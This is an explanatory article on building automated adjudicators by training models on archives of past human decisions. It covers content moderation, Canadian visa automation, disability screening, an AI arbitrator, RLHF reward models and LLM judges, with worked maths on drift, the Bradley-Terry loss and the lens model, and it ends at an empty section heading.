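# Training Automated Adjudicators on Past Human Decisions

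## What it means to train a judge on past decisions

An automated adjudicator is a computer model that decides cases, sorts them or scores them, in place of a human reviewer or ahead of one. The cases may be posts that users have reported to a social media company, applications to a public agency, disputes before an arbitration body, or answers that a chatbot has written. A common way to build such a model starts from an archive: the stored record of past cases and of what human reviewers decided in each. Engineers train the model on the archive until its answers come close to the reviewers' answers, and then run it on cases that nobody has decided yet. Distillation is a fair name for this, since part of the reviewers' judgement passes into the model and part stays behind. (Machine-learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, for training one model on the outputs of another.)

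The most obvious motive for automating adjudication is the volume of cases. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR, 2026), which runs the US immigration courts, completed nearly 974,000 cases in fiscal year 2026 and reports cutting its backlog by more than 678,000 since January 2025. It also hired over 300 permanent judges in fiscal year 2026, so a backlog alone does not force an agency to automate. But human judgement is far more expensive than a model's. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that paying a person to judge which of two chatbot answers is better costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while the same judgement from an AI model costs under a cent.

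Consistency is another motive. Two reviewers may decide similar cases differently, and so may one reviewer on different days. This variation is noise when no relevant difference between the cases explains it. Long rulebooks make the problem worse. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 26,298 words in Meta's content policy, which is more than a moderator can keep in mind while working through a queue. A trained model with fixed settings gives the same text the same answer every time, though that answer can be wrong. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-made preference data has low noise and high bias.

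Moderation work may also harm the people who do it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one company. Just under a quarter reported moderate to severe distress, and a third scored at a level associated with clinical depression. Those exposed to distressing material daily scored worse than those exposed weekly or monthly. A survey taken at one time cannot prove that the work caused the distress, but the worse scores among those with daily exposure suggest that it did. About four in five of the company's moderators responded, so the result is probably not explained by unhappy moderators being more likely to take part.

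Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is acting on motives like these. In March, Meta (2026) said it was handing more enforcement to AI to improve accuracy. By June, AI was already doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta says the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans in its latest tests, while its own staff say the systems miss nuance, especially outside English. Both statements could be true. The number of mistakes depends on whose verdicts are treated as correct, and average accuracy can rise across millions of easy posts while accuracy on hard posts falls.

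### One post, one row

Take an invented case. On a forum for allotment gardeners, one member writes to another: "Touch my water butt again and you're next on the compost heap." A third member reports it. The moderator on duty is unsure, because gardeners on this forum talk like that. So the moderator opens the older threads and finds that the two have teased each other for years, but also that the target asked last week for it to stop. A colleague thinks the post is a joke and would leave it up. They argue for a few minutes. Rule 4, as it stands that day, forbids "threats, including joking ones", and in the end the moderator removes the post. The forum's software adds a row to a table:

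| Text | Rule cited | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch my water butt again and you're next on the compost heap. | 4 | Removed | 9 March 2025 |

The row doesn't record the moderator's hesitation. The moderator might have put the odds at sixty to forty, but the verdict column holds the same word it would hold for a death threat with a home address attached. The row also omits the colleague's disagreement and the older threads, including the request to stop, which may have settled the matter. The "4" gives the rule's number but not its wording on 9 March. Someone could use the date to recover that wording, but only if the forum has kept its old rulebooks.

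This moderator had time to hesitate. Spence and DeMarco note that commercial moderators often have between 10 and 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a shift. Many of the decisions in a real archive therefore involved little deliberation.

Some archives hold more information. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, stores a rationale and a structured summary of the content with each past case. Its test collection of 50,000 posts also has a field for whether an exception to the rules applied, and why, but the models never received that field as input. Information can therefore be lost both when somebody designs the record and when somebody chooses which fields the model will see.

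### From rows to a model

The recorded answer attached to a case is its label. A classifier is a model that takes a case and predicts the label. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) describes the early kind, which came after simple lists of banned words and which predicts from the words that appear in a message. Each word has a weight. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in the post, together with a constant, to get a sum s, and turns s into a probability of removal:

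p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. Training is the search for good weights. The program compares each row's prediction with its label (1 for removed, 0 for left up) and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. On a gardening forum, "compost" appears in thousands of harmless posts, so its weight will settle low, and the classifier will probably give the post about the water butt a low score. The post's label is 1, so the program raises the weights of all its words slightly. One such row changes almost nothing, but a few hundred removed posts quarrelling about rainwater could lead the classifier to give higher scores to posts that mention water butts.

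Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is roughly a word. To do that well, the model has to represent what whole sentences mean, so it can distinguish a threat made of harmless words from advice on composting. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the labelled rows.

To find out whether training worked, researchers test the model on rows they held back. Lu and colleagues trained on 40,000 of their posts, used 5,000 more to choose settings, and kept the last 5,000 for the test. Accuracy can be a poor measure when few posts break the rules. In a random sample of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% to break the rules, so a model that approved everything would be right 97.3% of the time. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of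 flagged posts that deserved a flag, and recall, the share of posts deserving a flag that got one. F1 is a kind of average of the two that falls towards zero if either does.

A held-out test measures how often a model agrees with the archived decisions. If the colleague was right about the compost heap and the moderator was wrong to remove the post, a model that also removes it still gains a point.

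Modern chatbots are trained using the same steps. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a case is a prompt with two possible answers, and the label records which answer a person preferred. Lambert describes three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model to score any answer. Then they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is an automated adjudicator because it judges answers in place of the people whose choices it was trained on, and it can judge far more answers than they could read. Lambert stresses that its score is only a proxy for what users want, and that optimising too much for it makes the chatbot worse.

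### Past decisions or written rules

An organisation could give a language model its written rules instead of past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues compare this choice to the one between civil law, which works from codes, and common law, which works from earlier rulings. On their random sample of Bluesky posts, the best model reached an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples of past decisions. The sample held only about 27 rule-breaking posts, too few for that gap to be meaningful. The more important difference was that using examples took about three times as much money and time with the leading commercial models. However, they put the examples in the model's instructions, so the experiment did not test the effect of training on thousands of decisions.

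Written rules are easier to update. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, points out that classifiers with fixed categories need retraining when the rules change, while a model that reads a policy needs only a new document. But that model still relies on past language to interpret the policy. "No threats" leaves open whether the compost heap is a threat, and the model has to decide from the language it was trained on. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) makes this objection, calling that language a "warped mirror" of how people spoke before and in other places.

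Many current systems use both past decisions and a written policy. Lu and colleagues tested some that combine fine-tuning on labelled posts with a written policy, including one that also looks up similar past cases. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) treats policy and precedent as separate factors whose effects researchers can measure one at a time.

### Loss and drift

Even if the gardening forum kept the same members, rules and quarrels forever after the model went into service, the model would still lack whatever the rows left out. This loss has already happened by the time training ends. Some of the missing information may be recoverable from many decisions taken together. If moderators removed half of a hundred similar jokes, a well-trained classifier will give such jokes a probability near 0.5, which is something like hesitation. The request to stop can't be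 recovered, because it was never in the table.

Even if the rows were perfect, with every thread, doubt and rule attached, the forum would keep changing. The model would match the forum as it was in the archive, but it would match the current forum less well each month. This growing mismatch is called drift. A held-out test is a weak guard against loss or drift when its rows come from the same table and the same months as the training rows. An organisation has to record more about each decision to reduce loss, and keep collecting new decisions to deal with drift.

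There are two kinds of drift, and some notation helps distinguish them. Let x be a case and y the right decision on it. P(x) is how often each kind of case arrives, and P(y given x) is the probability that y is the right decision for x. Their product is the joint distribution P(x, y), and an archive is at best a sample from it.

Case drift is a change in P(x). In the autumn, sellers of fake seeds discover the forum and fill it with advertisements of a kind its moderators have never seen. The right decision on every older kind of post stays the same, but more of the posts are now ones the model handles badly. If the model is right on 98% of familiar posts and 60% of the new advertisements, its overall accuracy falls from about 97% when the advertisements are 2% of posts to about 87% when they are 30%, though neither the model nor the rules have changed.

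Norm drift is a change in P(y given x). In June the forum's members vote to strike "including joking ones" from rule 4. The post about the compost heap should now stay up, though its wording hasn't changed. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, give the example of tax law, where a new statute changes which taxpayers count as compliant. They call this class drift, and others call it concept drift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, calls it perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y given x) is what a classifier estimates. Some of the old rows are now false, so training on more of them makes the model worse, whereas under case drift the old rows remain true and the archive only lacks new ones.

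Lu and colleagues isolated norm drift by changing the policy while keeping the posts the same. The revision changed the correct label on 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. A fine-tuned model's precision, averaged over four levels of risk, fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. A model that kept giving its old answers would show roughly the same drop. It would keep its old success rate on the four-fifths of posts whose labels did not change, and it would be right on the rest only where an old error happened to match the new policy.

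In real archives, it is seldom easy to separate a change of judges from a change in how the same judges decide. In June 2026 US immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Part of the rise is due to new judges, since only 43% of those who decided asylum cases that fiscal year had served before the current administration took office. But TRAC, which compiles the courts' records, also followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-fourths of them denied a larger share at the end than at the start, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. A model trained on the 2021 decisions would poorly predict what the same judges decide now.

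It is harder to say whether that is norm drift. A denial rate depends on which claims arrive and on how judges treat them, and the claims of 2026 may differ from those of 2021. To separate a change in the claims from a change in the judging, someone would have to give the same files to judges from both years. Even if the judges did become stricter with identical claims, that would not show that the right decision had changed.

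## How archives are turned into adjudicators

The gardening forum's classifier outputs the probability that a post would be removed. Someone still has to decide how to use it. The forum could automatically delete every post that scores above 0.9, or it could use the score only to put the highest-scoring posts at the top of a moderator's queue. Organisations that build adjudicators from archives all adjust a model until its answers resemble past decisions. They differ more in what those decisions record, what form the model's answer takes, and who acts on it.

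### Removals on Reddit

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators who remove comments that break them. In 2019 Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues built Crossmod to help these moderators, after interviewing 11 of them about the tools they already used. The system is old now, but its construction is easy to follow.

The removed comments used for training came from an earlier study by the same group, *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), which had gathered about 2.8 million comments that moderators removed from 100 large subreddits. For each subreddit, the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell removed comments from those that stayed up. *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on a later moderation system, places this work among embedding-based classifiers. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or passage, and words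 used in similar ways get similar numbers. An embedding-based classifier can therefore give a high score to an insult that wasn't in its training data if moderators removed comments containing similar words. A classifier that learns a separate weight for each word can't do this because it has no weight for the new insult.

A new comment goes to all the classifiers, and Crossmod counts how many of them would remove it. Suppose 93 of 100 would remove one comment and only 8 would remove another. The first probably contains something that moderators almost everywhere reject, such as a racial slur. The second may break a local rule, as a joke would in a subreddit that permits only serious answers. The count estimates how widely moderators across Reddit would object, which no single subreddit's archive could show. Each subreddit's moderators choose a threshold and decide whether Crossmod removes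 the comments above it or reports them for a person to check.

Four moderators tested Crossmod on comments from two subreddits with over ten million subscribers each. It was 86% accurate at identifying the comments they would remove. The moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, yet 98.3% of those comments were still online. Four people are a small panel, but their individual quirks are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The gap also matters for the training data, because a comment that stays up enters the archive as acceptable, even though often no moderator has looked at it.

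A drawback of pooling subreddits is that the same written rule can mean different things in different communities. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) points out that communities may share a rule such as "Be civil" while their moderators differ on what violates it, and that the stated rules seldom capture these differences. Its method trains a model on each community's data and uses it to score individual expressions. In effect, this recovers some of the moderators' unwritten criteria from their decisions.

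Training a model for every community is impractical when there are thousands. *MoMoE* instead combines the predictions of several specialised models. One of its two versions uses models that specialise in particular communities, and its performance varied with the community it moderated. The other uses models that specialise in kinds of violation, and it performed well more consistently. This suggests that much of what moderators learn in one community carries over to others, if the system sorts it by type of violation. *MoMoE* also gives moderators explanations of its predictions, on the view that they have knowledge of their communities that the model lacks.

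### Visa rules that can only approve

Wrongly refusing a visa can do more harm than wrongly removing a comment, because it can keep someone from a wedding or a funeral. Canada's immigration department has dealt with this by letting its tools approve applications but never refuse them.

According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, officers write some of the tools' rules from experience, and others come from machine learning. A program scans a large number of applications that officers have already reviewed and estimates how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. The training label is therefore an officer's past decision, just as it was a moderator's removal on Reddit. But this training produces a set of if-then rules, whereas Crossmod produced a vote among classifiers.

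The department keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud, so an invented example will have to do. Suppose that an archive holds 200,000 decided applications and that officers approved 88% of them. One common technique, the decision tree, looks for a yes-or-no question that splits the files into groups with very different approval rates. "Has the applicant visited Canada before and left on time?" might produce a group with 97% approval. Splitting that group again, by whether the applicant sent every required document, might produce a smaller one with 99.5%. The program can stop there and write a rule:

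*If the applicant has visited before, left on time and sent every required document, then the file is routine.*

A lawyer or a visa officer can read this rule and object to it, which nobody could usefully do with the millions of numbers inside a language model. The department has legal and policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules before they go into use. It says it makes no decisions on applications with "black-box" tools, whose logic people can't easily understand. But a rule this easy to read is also crude. An applicant who has never visited Canada may be just as certain of approval as one who has, and this rule would miss that. Because the tools can't refuse anyone, such an applicant only waits longer.

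The department illustrates the rest of the process with the visitor record, a document that lets a visitor stay in Canada longer. The tool first checks whether an application needs a full review by an officer, then sorts those that may not need one by complexity. Complex applications go to an officer, who reviews them from the beginning. For routine applications, the tool approves eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the requirements for a visitor record. An officer then does the criminal and security checks that determine whether the person is admissible to Canada, and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the tool's finding on eligibility.

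Officers also approve most of the files that the tool passes to them. But an officer who knows that the easy files have already been approved might become suspicious of the rest. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada evidently sees this risk. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), its briefing note for the minister, says that officers are trained not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse a file.

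Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine tools that automate decisions. Only four learn from past decisions, combining rules drawn from data with rules written by officers: those for overseas visitor visas, for visitor records, and for spouses and partners applying from inside and from outside Canada. The other five, including the one for electronic travel authorisations, use only officers' rules. The department began using the combined method in 2018 for visitor visa applications from China and India, and extended it to the rest of the world in January 2022.

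The department also says in the briefing note that it does not use "intelligent automation", which it describes as using AI for learning and decision-making. This is true only in the narrow sense that nothing in the system rewrites its own rules. A program learns from past files, people approve what it has found, and the approved rules then stay fixed until people change them. By that standard, the gardening forum's classifier wouldn't be intelligent automation either, since its weights stop changing before it classifies any new posts.

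The promise never to refuse also allows a model that learns from bad outcomes. In 2023 the department launched its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which looks for patterns in cases where officers confirmed an attempt to misuse the immigration programmes, for example with forged documents. The department uses the patterns to pick out new applications that may need further verification, so past findings of fraud influence which applicants face extra checks. Officers deciding individual applications don't see the tool's output directly, and the department describes a two-step human process meant to keep anyone from refusing a file merely because software flagged it.

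The US Social Security Administration gives its model less power than Canada gives its own. The agency's Quick Disability Determination process uses a predictive model to screen new applications for disability benefits. The agency developed the process to find adults and children whose conditions are so serious that they clearly meet the standard (Social Security Administration, 2022). According to the agency's *Fast-Track Processes*, the model identifies cases where a favourable decision is highly likely and medical evidence is readily available, and the agency has used it nationally since February 2008. The agency moves these claims forward in the queue, but the model does not approve them, even in part.

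Its first criterion, how likely a claim is to succeed, depends mostly on the applicant's condition, while its second, whether the evidence is readily available, may depend on how well a hospital keeps its records. Two equally sick people could therefore wait for different lengths of time. The agency might reasonably accept that, because a claim with missing records is slow to decide no matter who handles it.

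### An arbitrator trained on awards

In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to have a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. The decision, called an award, usually gives reasons, so an archive of awards holds much more information per case than an archive of removals or approvals. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator built from its own archive.

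The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) says that the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing. An article in Law360 (2025) puts the archive at about 1,400 cases, all decided on documents alone. Both figures are far smaller than Crossmod's 2.8 million removals, but the developers started with models that could already process text. Feiner (2026), in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, reports that the system runs on OpenAI's models, and that its draft awards refer to handbooks in which human arbitrators describe how they evaluate parts of a case. The system also uses a library of structured prompts, which are prepared instructions for the model. The arbitrators' judgement therefore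 reaches the system by several routes, and training on awards is only one of them. Finding out how much the awards contribute would take an experiment, such as running the same cases through the same model and prompts without them.

The system accepts only disputes that the parties are willing to have decided on documents, without a hearing. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) notes that this excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is credible. The restriction also improves the archive, because an arbitrator in a documents-only case decides on the documents in the file, and a model can in principle read everything the arbitrator read. The gardening forum's archive lacked this advantage, since the moderator had read old threads that were not in the table. Law360 calls a collection of documents-only cases relatively unusual and sees finding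 others as an obstacle to expansion.

Each case goes through several rounds of drafting and checking, which the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page sets out:

1. Both parties agree to use the system. Without that agreement, the case proceeds as an ordinary arbitration.
2. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
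3. The AI produces a timeline and summaries of the case and its main issues, on which the parties can comment.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the list of key issues, edits it, and then gives feedback on the AI's analysis of each one.
5. The AI drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises it where necessary, finalises it and issues it.

The parties can correct the AI when it misunderstands their arguments. But they never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so only the human arbitrator can catch a mistake in how it weighs those arguments.

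The Association says that the human arbitrator always decides the case, and describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysis and summary. But according to Mayer Brown, Svetlana Gitman of the Association told a webinar that the system "is designed to replicate a human judgment". Its draft awards also include a proposed winner. Legally, the arbitrator who signs the award decides the case. Whether the arbitrator also decides it in practice depends on how often arbitrators change the outcome in the draft, and on whether they study the file closely enough to notice when they should.

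Before launch, the Association compared the system's work with completed cases. The American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides, gives "human parity" as the benchmark, not perfection. Feiner reports the Association's view that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human arbitrator. This comparison is useful, but equal rates of disagreement can hide a bias towards one side. For example, two human arbitrators might disagree in 15% of cases, with neither favouring contractors more than the other does. The AI might also disagree with human arbitrators in 15% of cases, but always because it sides with the contractor. An arbitrator who has already read the AI's draft may also agree with it more readily than one who starts from the file.

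The published savings also need care, because those quoted up to March 2026 were forecasts or came from trials. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), from a law firm, says the system had not yet issued an award by then, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The Association's page cites early results of 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of 35% or more. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a February briefing from another law firm, reports the Association's projection that a case would take 30 to 45 days instead of the current 60 to 75. That would save 40–50% of the time, comparing the ends of the ranges, which is about double the figure on the Association's page.

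The American Arbitration Association has since opened the system to commercial as well as construction disputes. It still handles only two-party cases decided on documents alone. According to the Association's *AI Arbitrator Release 1.6* notes, it accepts only claims for money, and binding arbitration is unavailable in California.

In March the American Arbitration Association (2026) also announced a Resolution Simulator, which one party can use without the other's agreement. It applies the system's reasoning and analysis to that party's submissions alone and produces a non-binding simulated decision. A builder might use it to judge whether a claim is worth pursuing or what settlement to accept. If the simulator becomes popular, the archive of old awards could influence many disputes that settle without reaching an arbitrator.

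### Preferences and the reward model

AI developers who use RLHF usually build their archive specifically for training. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to stop a compost heap from smelling. Answer A suggests mixing in dry leaves and turning the heap. Answer B praises the question, recommends an expensive powder and runs to six paragraphs. A person prefers A, and that choice becomes a row in the archive.

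From many such rows, developers fit a reward model. They usually start with a trained language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a single number, the score r. Nobody has told the model what score any answer should get. The labels say only which of two answers won, so the developers need a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, statisticians who published it in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

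P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here the sigmoid turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person will prefer one answer over the other, just as it turned a sum of word weights into a probability of removal. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. As the gap grows, the predicted probability that the person will prefer the higher-scoring answer approaches 100%.

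Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each row, the program computes a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the person chose:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss uses the natural logarithm. Suppose the model scores answer a at 1.2 and answer b at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that a person will prefer a with probability 0.69. The person did prefer a, so the loss is 0.37. It would have been 1.17 if the person had chosen b. The table shows how the loss depends on the gap.

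| r(a) − r(b) | Predicted chance that a person prefers a | Loss if the person chose a | Loss if the person chose b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Each row pushes the gap towards the recorded choice with a force equal to one minus the probability the model gave that choice. When the gap is 0.8, a choice of a widens it with a force of 0.31, and a choice of b narrows it with a force of 0.69. Choices that the model rated less likely therefore change the model more, including those that people made by mistake.

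Suppose that ten people compare the two answers and seven prefer a. Training settles at a predicted probability of 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If all ten prefer a, no judgments favor a smaller gap, so the gap keeps widening until training ends or another constraint limits it. The gap measures how consistently people prefer one answer, not how strongly. Ten people with a faint preference for a would therefore produce a larger gap than seven who love it and three who hate it.

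The formula also lets the model predict comparisons nobody made. If r(a) exceeds r(b) by 0.8 and r(b) exceeds r(c) by 0.5, then r(a) exceeds r(c) by 1.3, and the model predicts that 79% of people would prefer a to c. This assumes that the options can be ranked on a single scale. If most people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores can fit all three majorities.

Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction and every loss unchanged, so a score of 3 doesn't mean that an answer is good. If both answers about the compost heap were useless and the developers offered no way to reject both, the person would still have picked one, and the row would look like any other.

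Once the developers start using the scores to train the chatbot, the people who made the comparisons are no longer involved. Crossmod's moderators could review a flagged comment and overrule the software. In RLHF, people can intervene by testing the finished chatbot or collecting new comparisons.

### Judges that explain themselves

A reward model returns only a number, whereas an LLM judge writes text and so can give a reason as well. Developers can use an ordinary language model as a judge by giving it instructions and a marking scheme. They can also fine-tune one on an archive of verdicts with explanations, which is closer to what the American Arbitration Association did with its awards.

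Each training row begins with the user's request, one or two answers and usually the criteria for judging them. The row then gives the text that the judge should learn to write, typically an explanation followed by a verdict. The verdict may be a mark from 1 to 5 or the name of the better answer. For the compost question, the target text might be: "Answer a gives two steps that the user can take at once. Answer b is long and recommends an unnecessary purchase. Better answer: a."

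The training then works as it does for any language model. At each position in the target text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Because the model predicts each token from everything before it, the verdict can depend on the written explanation only if the explanation comes first. Otherwise, the model writes a justification for a verdict it has already given.

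If the explanation has 150 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict contributes only one of the 151 terms in this loss. Unless developers give the verdict extra weight, training mostly improves the wording of the explanation. A judge could then learn the style of good assessments faster than it learns to reach accurate verdicts, so developers need to test the verdicts separately, on rows they kept out of training.

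LLM judges that compare pairs of answers sometimes favour an answer because of its position. A common remedy is to include each pair in the training data twice, once in each order, with the verdict adjusted to match, so that position doesn't predict which answer won.

*Prometheus*, by Seungone Kim and colleagues (2023), is an early example of such a judge. They fine-tuned an openly available language model on 100,000 answers, each with written feedback and a mark from 1 to 5, using about 1,000 marking schemes. In a test with 45 marking schemes, its marks had a correlation of 0.897 with those of human evaluators, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 0.882 in the same test. GPT-4 had also written the training feedback, so the archive contained a model's verdicts, and the human evaluators only checked the result. Machine-learning researchers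 use "distillation" in this narrower sense, to mean training one model on another's output.

Having the larger model write explanations is cheaper than paying people to write them, but the judge then learns from the larger model's mistakes too. A high correlation between the judge's marks and those of human evaluators can also hide a constant error. If the judge gave every answer exactly one mark more than the evaluators did, the correlation would still be 1. This would not affect the ranking of answers, but it would matter if a developer used the marks to decide which answers were good enough to release.

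The table sets the systems side by side.

| System | Label, or what the model predicts | Output | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossmod | Whether the moderators of each subreddit would remove the comment | A count of the classifiers that would remove it | Moderators set the threshold and choose between removal and a report |
| Canada's tools with learned rules | Whether an officer would approve the file | Automatic approval of eligibility, or referral to an officer | Officers check admissibility, make the final decision and handle every refusal |
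| Quick Disability Determination | Whether a favourable decision is highly likely and evidence is readily available | A place in the fast queue | Agency staff decide the claim |
| AI arbitrator | An award with reasons | Summaries, an analysis of the issues and a draft award | An arbitrator reviews, revises and issues the award |
| Reward model | Which of two answers a person preferred | A score for any answer | Developers use the scores to train a chatbot, with nobody reviewing each one |
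| Fine-tuned LLM judge | An explanation and a verdict, from people or from another model | An explanation and a verdict on a new answer | Developers use the verdicts to compare or train models, and may check a sample |

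## Why a model of a reviewer can beat the reviewer, and which errors it keeps

A model trained to imitate reviewers can be more accurate than the reviewers themselves. More than fifty years ago, psychologists fitted simple equations to a person's own judgements and found that the equations often came closer to the truth than the person did. This is the best argument for distillation, and the mathematics behind it also shows when distillation should fail.

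### Twenty-nine psychologists and their equations

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed judgements by 29 clinical psychologists about 861 psychiatric patients. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed about half of the patients as clearly psychotic and the rest as clearly neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

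For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted a linear regression. This finds the 11 weights whose weighted sum of scores comes closest to that psychologist's ratings. The true diagnoses played no part in the fitting. The technique's name is judgmental bootstrapping, which Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes as translating an expert's rules into a quantitative model. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something else.)

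Goldberg measured accuracy by correlation with the diagnoses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The advantage also held on new cases. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the other nine-tenths, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. A gain of 0.03 is small, but it required no new information about the patients.

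*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a 1971 study that found the same effect in admissions to the University of Oregon's graduate programme in psychology. In 1969, faculty members rated 111 students on a scale from 1, for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding students. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, while a model of the committee correlated 0.25 with them.

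The Oregon comparison is weak evidence on its own, for two reasons that don't apply to Goldberg's study. First, the committee kept changing its rating scale, so its correlation of 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, and a sample that small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. Second, the committee had already rejected the applicants it liked least, and leaving them out probably makes its ratings look less accurate than they were.

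### The lens model equation

A tired or distracted psychologist adds noise to the ratings, which reduces their accuracy. A regression fitted to hundreds of ratings mostly averages the noise out. It keeps the psychologist's general policy and applies it the same way every time.

But the psychologist may also depart from that policy for good reasons, and the regression throws those departures away as well. The lens model equation, which psychologists developed in 1964, shows which effect wins. It starts from two linear regressions on the same inputs, one predicting the truth and the other predicting the judge's verdicts:

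r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the verdicts and the truth.
- Re is the correlation between the truth and the regression's predictions of it. It measures how much a weighted sum of the inputs can reveal about the truth.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the regression's predictions of them. Inconsistency lowers it, and so does any use of information that the regression can't represent.
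- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It equals 1 when the judge weights the inputs in the best proportions.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions miss. It is positive when the judge's departures from policy tend to be in the direction of the truth.

The model of the judge always follows its own formula, so its Rs is 1. The second term of the equation is then zero, and the model's accuracy is G × Re.

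Suppose that Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and G is 0.95. The model scores 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 whatever C is. The judge's score depends on C:

| C | Judge's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.532 | 0.665 |
| 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.665 |
| 0.31 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 0.5 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

When C is 0.1, the judge has a little information that the model lacks, but inconsistency hurts the judge's performance more than that information helps. At about 0.31, the judge and the model perform equally well. When C is 0.5, the model lacks so much of what the judge knows that replacing the judge would be a mistake.

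Goldberg's psychologists had an average C of 0.08, and with the other values in the study they would have needed about 0.13 to match their models. They knew something that the models missed, but not enough to predict as accurately as the models did.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. This average scored 0.35, better than the typical model, and a model of the average scored slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the inconsistency, so a model had little left to remove. A panel may therefore do better than a model of one member, but few organisations can afford a panel for every case.

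C can reflect information missing from the recorded inputs, such as the target's request to stop, which the gardening forum's table left out. C can also be positive because the judge combines the recorded inputs in a way that a weighted sum can't express, for instance by treating a threat as a joke only when the two members are friends. A more flexible model could learn this second kind of knowledge. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of the same psychologists' ratings, found that certain nonlinear models fitted the ratings better than the linear model did.

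Flexibility also makes it easier for a model to learn the noise in past decisions. A regression with 11 weights averages out the noise in 861 ratings because it has too few weights to memorise them. A large language model has billions of weights and can memorise an archive row by row, including the mistaken decisions. Developers have to prevent this, for example by stopping training when accuracy on held-out rows no longer improves.

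### How much the judge contributes

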